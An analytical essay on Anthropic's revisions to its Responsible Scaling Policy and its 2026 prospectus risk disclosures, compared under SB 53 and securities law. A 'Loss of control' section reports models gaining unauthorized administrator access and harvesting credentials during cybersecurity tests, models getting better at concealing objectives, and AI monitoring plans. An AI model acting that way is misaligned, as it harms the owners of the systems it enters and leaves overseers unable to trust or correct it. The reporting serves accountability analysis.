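Williams and Freund, researchers at the AI governance institute GovAI, accept in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the collective problem is real but object that dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. Breaking a promise to pause would have caused a scandal, while publishing a report that admits a high risk and justifies the release probably won't. They fear that other developers will copy the retreat but not the new reports. They also argue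 that if the problem is a lack of collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation. In their view, it could also have made more promises that don't depend on rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals.

Even so, they came to view the change more favorably. They had always doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they prefer an honest statement of its limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They argue that keeping the old exception would have tempted the company to claim that its own models added little to the danger.

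The new policy leaves that temptation in place because Anthropic can still justify a release partly by arguing that its model adds little to the risk from other companies' models. If this argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish its reasoning, though it may redact parts.

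### An open amendment or a diluted code

The timing supports a skeptical reading. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to tighten security and show that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic decided that its latest model had not reached this threshold but wrote that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, it replaced the policy with one that dropped this threshold and set a much higher one for automated research.

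This resembles the numerical example in the discussion of disclosure theory, where a firm keeps its cheap pledges and replaces an expensive one with a vaguer one. Anthropic kept the ASL-3 safeguards, which it says it had implemented at reasonable cost, and dropped its commitment to stronger safeguards that it might not be able to build.

But Anthropic changed its policy more openly than companies changed their corporate codes. It announced the rewrite and gave specific reasons, some of them unflattering. The old versions remain online, so anyone can compare them. Anthropic also kept the stronger safeguards in the policy as recommendations, so critics can judge its conduct against them. BP's retreat from its production target is a closer precedent, because BP loosened its most expensive commitment publicly and gave reasons.

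The disclosure had one important weakness, which was that it gave readers the least help with the largest revision, version 3.0. In version 2.2, Anthropic promised to record "any differences from the prior draft in a change log". The entry for version 3.0 describes it as a "comprehensive rewrite" and links to the announcement, which never uses the word "pause". Anthropic published marked-up copies of versions 3.1 to 3.3 but not of 3.0. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, was more direct in a personal post. Williams and Freund quote him as calling the move away from implied commitments to pause "the biggest change of RSP v3".

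A reader who relied on the changelog could easily have missed the change, much as investors missed the new warnings about Baxter's infusion pump. Specialists noticed this change quickly. A list of the old commitments showing what happened to each would have helped readers, while a marked-up copy might not have helped much because the document was completely rewritten.

### Goals and reports in place of promises

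Anthropic added two kinds of document to compensate for the weaker commitments. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap lists goals that the company describes as "not hard commitments", and Anthropic will grade its own progress toward them. Its risk reports, due every three to six months, assess the dangers of its models and explain why the company went ahead with them. Williams and Freund particularly welcome the coverage of some models that Anthropic uses only in-house.

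The risk reports work like Britain's "comply or explain" system. Anthropic promises to keep any safeguard it describes in a report or to disclose noteworthy departures. British companies' explanations were often uninformative, so review by an outsider with full access would help. Anthropic says it is working toward regular outside review, but version 3.0 requires it only when a report covers a highly capable model and redacts so much that a reader can't judge its conclusions.

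The roadmap includes a safeguard against goals being quietly dropped, as many climate targets were. Anthropic promises to keep old roadmaps online, report any goals it misses, and try not to weaken a goal just because it can't reach it. In April it reported achieving two goals, which were to launch some security research projects and to complete an internal report on data retention. Both mainly required it to start or write something, so its response to a missed goal will be more informative.

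### Small revisions to important definitions

Minor changes in the later versions need attention. Anthropic has changed its definition of a "highly capable" model twice since February, and that definition determines when its remaining promises to delay apply.

In version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a model met the definition if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Version 3.1 (2026) added a test based on whether AI could replace the company's research staff. It also changed the speed test to compare the pace of progress with what it would have been without significant help from AI. Version 3.4 requires the pace to be double that rate and also double the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much.

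To illustrate the difference with invented numbers, suppose the fastest sustained progress without AI's help was 10 points a year on some capability scale. Progress without AI would now have slowed to 6 points a year, but with AI it is 12. Because 12 is double 6, the speed test in version 3.1 is met if automation is a plausible cause. The test in version 3.4 is not met, because the rate would have to reach 20, double the fastest sustained rate without AI.

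Anthropic explains in the changelog that it wants to detect the start of rapid self-improvement, not AI tools that merely offset a slowdown. That aim is reasonable, and the July definition may be closer to February's than April's was. But Anthropic called the April revision "mostly clarificatory", and a lawyer advising on SB 53 might have judged it immaterial, even though in the example the revision would have determined whether a promise to delay could apply at all.

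The revised weapons threshold in version 3.3 is hard to classify as a tightened or loosened commitment. The earlier threshold covered models that could significantly help a team cause damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19. The new one requires only damage comparable to Covid-19's, which makes it easier to reach, but the model must also be able to replace a scarce world-leading specialist, which makes it harder to reach.

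Version 3.4 also tightens one requirement and loosens another. Anthropic must now disclose when it redacts a public risk report, but it no longer has to show the complete report to all staff with regular clearance, only to at least 200 employees. The company cites its growth and the sensitivity of some information. Fewer insiders will be able to notice if a public report leaves out something important.

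### Causes other than the law

None of these revisions shows that SB 53 made a developer weaken its promises. The law did not bind Anthropic to its scaling policy. It also did not prompt the company's explanations, since Anthropic has kept a changelog with reasons since 2024. If the law had applied, Anthropic would have had to publish version 3.0 and a justification within 30 days. It published both on the same day, so the rule on changes would not have stopped the revision.

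The law may have affected Anthropic's voluntary policy indirectly, because once the company had a separate document for regulators, it could rewrite the voluntary policy without changing the binding one. Nobody can observe whether, without the law, Anthropic would have kept firmer promises in a single document because breaking them carried no penalty, or would have weakened them sooner.

Other pressures changed over the same months. Anthropic cites competition and a political climate that favors growth over regulation. Models improved quickly, and some, including Astra, reached thresholds that had once seemed distant. The EU's code has its own rules on updates, and the European Commission gained its enforcement powers in August. Anthropic was also heading toward a public offering, and its statements to investors could expose it to lawsuits over promises it fails to keep.

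With so few developers, one company's decision can look like a trend. Counting revisions is also unfair to the most open firms. Anthropic accounts for most of the revisions in the table partly because it numbers, dates and explains even small changes, while a developer that edited its framework without a changelog would look more consistent.

The data cover less than a year, but they show that a developer can loosen an important commitment openly and give substantial reasons for it, which many British companies failed to do. They also show that a developer can keep its most ambitious goals outside the document the state enforces. It is too early to tell whether most developers will do either.

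A better test would track the binding frameworks over time. SaferAI scored Anthropic's scaling policy instead of its compliance framework because the scaling policy was more comprehensive. If researchers repeat the study, they should score both documents on the same 65 criteria. If the voluntary policy's score fell while the compliance framework's score held steady, that would suggest the legal duty helps preserve commitments, though perhaps only the modest ones a developer was willing to make binding.

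## Anthropic's prospectus and its safety policy compared

Anthropic has also had to describe the risks of its models to investors before selling shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26, covers many of the same dangers as its safety policy and risk reports. The company can rewrite its voluntary policy at any time, but a misleading prospectus could cost it billions of dollars.

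The risk warnings in Anthropic's prospectus are exceptionally long. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports 93 pages of risk factors out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 for its rival SpaceX. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) gives a count of 69,800 words for Anthropic's risk factors, compared with 15,600 for Meta's when it went public. Anthropic's risk section alone is longer than the median annual report that Dyer and colleagues measured for 2013. Length is weak evidence of candor, since long warnings also help companies in court, and page counts don't show whether Anthropic or SpaceX described its AI risks more specifically.

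The offering closed on November 20. Anthropic (2026) announced that investors had bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for a total of about $93.5 billion. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion even without the shares that the underwriters had an option to buy, compared with the $75 billion SpaceX raised in June.

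### Liability for a prospectus

Investors who sue under section 11 of the Securities Act don't have to prove intent, and they usually don't have to show that they read the prospectus. They can sue the company, its directors, the executives who signed, the underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) and experts such as auditors. Everyone except the company can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, so the underwriters have a strong reason to question the company's claims before the sale.

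Section 11 ties damages to the offering price. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Anthropic's shares fell from an offering price of $83 to $63 because investors learned that a claim about its safeguards was false. Someone who bought in the offering could recover up to $20 a share, less any part of the fall that Anthropic proved had another cause. For all the shares sold, the maximum would be about $22.5 billion, or 22,500 times SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation. But if the shares had risen to $150 and then fallen to $90, investors would recover nothing under section 11, because the shares would still be worth more than the offering price.

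Section 12 lets buyers return their shares for a refund if the seller used a misleading prospectus or made misleading oral statements during a public offering. A seller can avoid liability by proving that it didn't know of the falsehood and couldn't have discovered it with reasonable care. Neither section protects the investors who bought Anthropic shares in a private placement at the same time. Both have a three-year limit, so nobody could use them to sue over a false claim that came to light in 2030.

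The 1995 safe harbor excludes first offerings like Anthropic's. The usual rationale is that investors can compare an established company's forecasts with its earlier ones, whereas a new issuer has no such record and a strong motive to oversell its shares. Anthropic can use the safe harbor for many of its later forecasts, so optimistic claims about future safeguards are riskier in the prospectus than in many later statements.

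The company has more protection for its opinions. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), a pharmacy company had told investors it believed its contracts with drug makers were legal, and the government later sued over some of them. The Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion does not violate section 11 just because it proves wrong. But an opinion can be misleading if the company leaves out important facts about its basis, for example that its own lawyers disagreed.

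### Loss of control

In the prospectus, Anthropic addressed the worst outcome indirectly. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the company as writing that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers" that advanced AI without proper safeguards could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic added that such systems could take harmful actions on a large scale without human intervention.

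Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, objects that the company mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and played down the danger to sound like a normal business. The criticism has some force. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, notes that chief executive Dario Amodei has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10 and 25 percent. "Concerns have been raised" is a much weaker statement and almost impossible to prove false. If the company stated a probability, investors could challenge the basis for that opinion under *Omnicare*.

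Anthropic was more direct about events that had already happened. It disclosed that four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Mills reports that one model used a password it found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

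The company also warned about relying on its own models, which write much of its code and increasingly do its research, including safety research. A misaligned model, one that behaves in ways its developers don't intend, could undermine that work. Nolan reports that Anthropic also warned that models have become better at concealing their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment "may decline".

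Unlike the warnings, the company's August risk report gives a rating that readers can compare with the previous one. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an internal model that it had no plans to release. "Low" is imprecise, but readers can see from the change that the company thinks the danger has grown.

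Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this part of the risk report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but removed nothing.

Anthropic's safety policy also describes what the company intends to do about a loss of control. In the prospectus, Anthropic warned that as it uses Claude to speed up its work, it "may lose visibility" into processes that humans then struggle to understand. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that, in the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical AI development activity and use AI to search the records for suspicious behavior by people or models. Investors who read only the prospectus would therefore need the policy to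 judge the company's response.

### Safeguards that fall behind

Anthropic told investors that its models' capabilities might "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. In the passage Ortutay quotes, it said this could lead to safety incidents, regulatory intervention, reputational harm and damage to "our business". Harm to other people appears mainly as a source of costs to the company, which is normal in a prospectus because its readers want to know what could reduce the value of their shares.

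The company also conceded that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented". Eth and Greer recommended this form of wording after Facebook got into trouble for describing a past event as a mere possibility. Investors learn from it that the problem is real, but not which safeguard failed or for how long.

The risk report described a lapse in more detail. Anthropic uses software filters called classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web reports that from May 2025 until April 2026 these filters did not run on contractors' chats, which numbered 133 million. A reader could not infer an eleven-month gap from a warning that safeguards "may fail to operate as intended". The detail also lets outsiders ask follow-up questions, such as why nobody noticed sooner.

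So Anthropic gave more specific information about this failure in a report it had voluntarily promised than in its general warnings to investors. One reason may be materiality, since a gap in the filters that led to no known attack might have little effect on the share price, even though it matters a great deal to someone judging whether the company keeps its safeguards running.

### Freedom to change commitments

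Anthropic has kept considerable freedom to change its safety commitments, and the prospectus does little to limit that freedom. Mowshowitz finds that the prospectus, like the safety policy, makes the most demanding steps depend on the rest of the industry. Anthropic would let outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow model development only as part of an industry-wide effort.

On November 2, Anthropic amended the prospectus to say that it had no plans to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, even if this became technically possible. It was also considering a change to its safety policy to preserve human control, according to 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*. "No plans" describes only the present, so if Anthropic made such a plan a month after the sale, the prospectus would still have been accurate when investors bought their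 shares. A promise never to let Claude do this, placed in the framework that SB 53 makes binding, would hold until the company published a change.

New shareholders have little power to make the company keep or drop a safety commitment. The founders hold a single special share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust generally elects a majority of the board. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Investors who dislike a change to the safety policy can still sell their shares.

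### Three versions of one warning

Anthropic's statements about how much AI is speeding up its research show most clearly how the two disclosure systems work. The safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, roughly a doubling in pace, and the company's remaining promises to delay a model depend on that threshold. Anthropic can meet it by expecting a doubling, even if it has not observed one.

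| Date in 2026 | Anthropic document | What the company wrote |
|---|---|---|
| August 14 | Public risk report | AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| October 26 | Form S-1 | It "may not identify" a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| November 2 | First amendment | It had failed to identify one in time in the past, and "may imminently meet" the threshold |
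| November 9 | Report on the new model Claude Mythos 5.2 | This model had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain |
| November 10 | Second amendment | The company had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

Zinner points out that the last two entries are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's expected progress. In the second amendment, Anthropic also deleted a sentence saying it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold.

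The August statement had already drawn criticism. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of July 15, but said the models might plausibly have crossed the threshold by then. It also said the public report understated the acceleration. METR had read the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was a factor just below 2. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered this estimate more likely too high than too low, but still wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

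METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. "Not yet by a factor of 2" is true of 1.97, but most readers would have assumed a larger gap. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR and Anthropic disagreed less than this may suggest, since Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both leaned toward thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July.

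If Anthropic had put the August sentence in its prospectus and left out its private doubts, investors could have argued that the sentence was a half-truth. They would still have had to show that the omission was material and that they lost money on their shares. California's attorney general would have a harder case over the risk report. SB 53 bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but METR agreed that the risk was low, and Anthropic could argue that its estimate was honest and reasonable.

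The rules for prospectuses probably help explain the November changes. Under Section 11, a registration statement's accuracy is assessed as of the day it takes effect, so Anthropic had a strong reason to correct the text before the sale. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) shows that the offering was still pending on November 17, a week after the company announced that it had met the threshold. The safety policy set no such deadline, and the next risk report might not have appeared until February.

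The new wording may have had other causes. METR published its findings on November 5, between the two amendments, and Anthropic released new models on November 9. SEC staff may also have asked questions. The SEC normally publishes its comment letters some weeks after a review ends, so researchers may be able to check whether the staff requested it.

Anthropic also had a commercial reason to tell investors about the acceleration. Mowshowitz describes having AI improve AI as the company's core business plan, and says Anthropic told investors that it would lose to rivals if it failed to do this. The acceleration that triggers a warning in the safety policy is also a selling point for the shares, so the disclosure is weaker evidence that liability can force a company to publish bad news.

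### What the prospectus added

The announcement about the threshold was the prospectus's most important addition to the public record on safety. Two days later, Zinner had found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page, so a safety researcher who followed only those pages would have missed it. Anthropic's admission that it had previously failed to spot an acceleration in time was also useful, because its promises depend on noticing when a threshold is near.

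Investors received little of the evidence behind the announcement. Zinner notes that Anthropic did not say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR had seen far more, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Section 11 liability gives readers some reason to believe Anthropic's conclusion, but they can't check the reasoning behind it.

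The financial pages also help readers judge the safety policy. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion and $895.4 billion in commitments for computing power. The commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at that quarter's rate, although revenue has been growing quickly. Some of the contracts require minimum payments even if demand falls. A long delay to a new model could therefore be extremely expensive, which affects how much readers can trust a promise to delay one.

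Anthropic also warned that a catastrophic incident might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry, according to Nolan. Any pressure that insurers put on developers with vague safety frameworks may therefore be weakest for the catastrophes that SB 53 was written to address.

Mowshowitz considers most of the prospectus repetitive boilerplate, though with some important passages. Mowshowitz was more impressed by the August risk report, and in *Anthropic Risk Report* praises the company for revealing alarming information that it did not have to disclose. Legal liability did not make the prospectus franker overall than the risk report. It seems to have improved disclosure most for particular facts that could become false before the sale.

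### Harm to people who own no shares

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, makes the broader criticism that the prospectus covers catastrophe, job losses and rogue AI agents only as risks to Anthropic. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions that workers may lose skills. Chakravorti proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" about the risks to everyone else, drawing on a register of 103 AI risks compiled with the charity Oxfam.

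Some of the examples are poor evidence that Anthropic omitted anything. They include a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm and Kenyan workers who labeled toxic content for OpenAI, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to discuss either in its prospectus. But the criticism is right that securities law is limited, because much of the harm a company's products do to other people may never show up in its accounts.

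Anthropic's legal form offers a partial remedy. It is a public benefit corporation, so Delaware law requires its directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by its conduct, and its stated public purpose. The company must also report periodically on how it has served those people. Chakravorti says its reports so far have described effort rather than results. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' balancing duty, so someone who was injured by a model but owns no shares could not bring that claim. In a listed company, the shareholders suing must own at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

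SB 53's transparency reports come closer to what Chakravorti wants, because they concern danger to the public. But they focus on catastrophic risk and would not have to cover lost skills or ordinary mistakes. They also lack the threat of private lawsuits that makes a company careful with its prospectus.

Those lawsuits can also discourage candor. Chakravorti notes that Anthropic listed its own openness as a risk factor, because opponents could cite its comments on the dangers of AI in court. A company worried about this will correct a false statement in its prospectus, but may also hesitate to volunteer details like the eleven-month gap in its filters. Its lawyers must now consider how shareholders might use each new risk report.

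Anthropic's first annual report after going public would normally show whether it updates its warnings as its models improve. But if the SEC adopts its May proposal, Anthropic could leave risk factors out of its annual reports for its first five years as a public company. Readers would then have no regular update to compare with the 69,800 words of risk factors from 2026.
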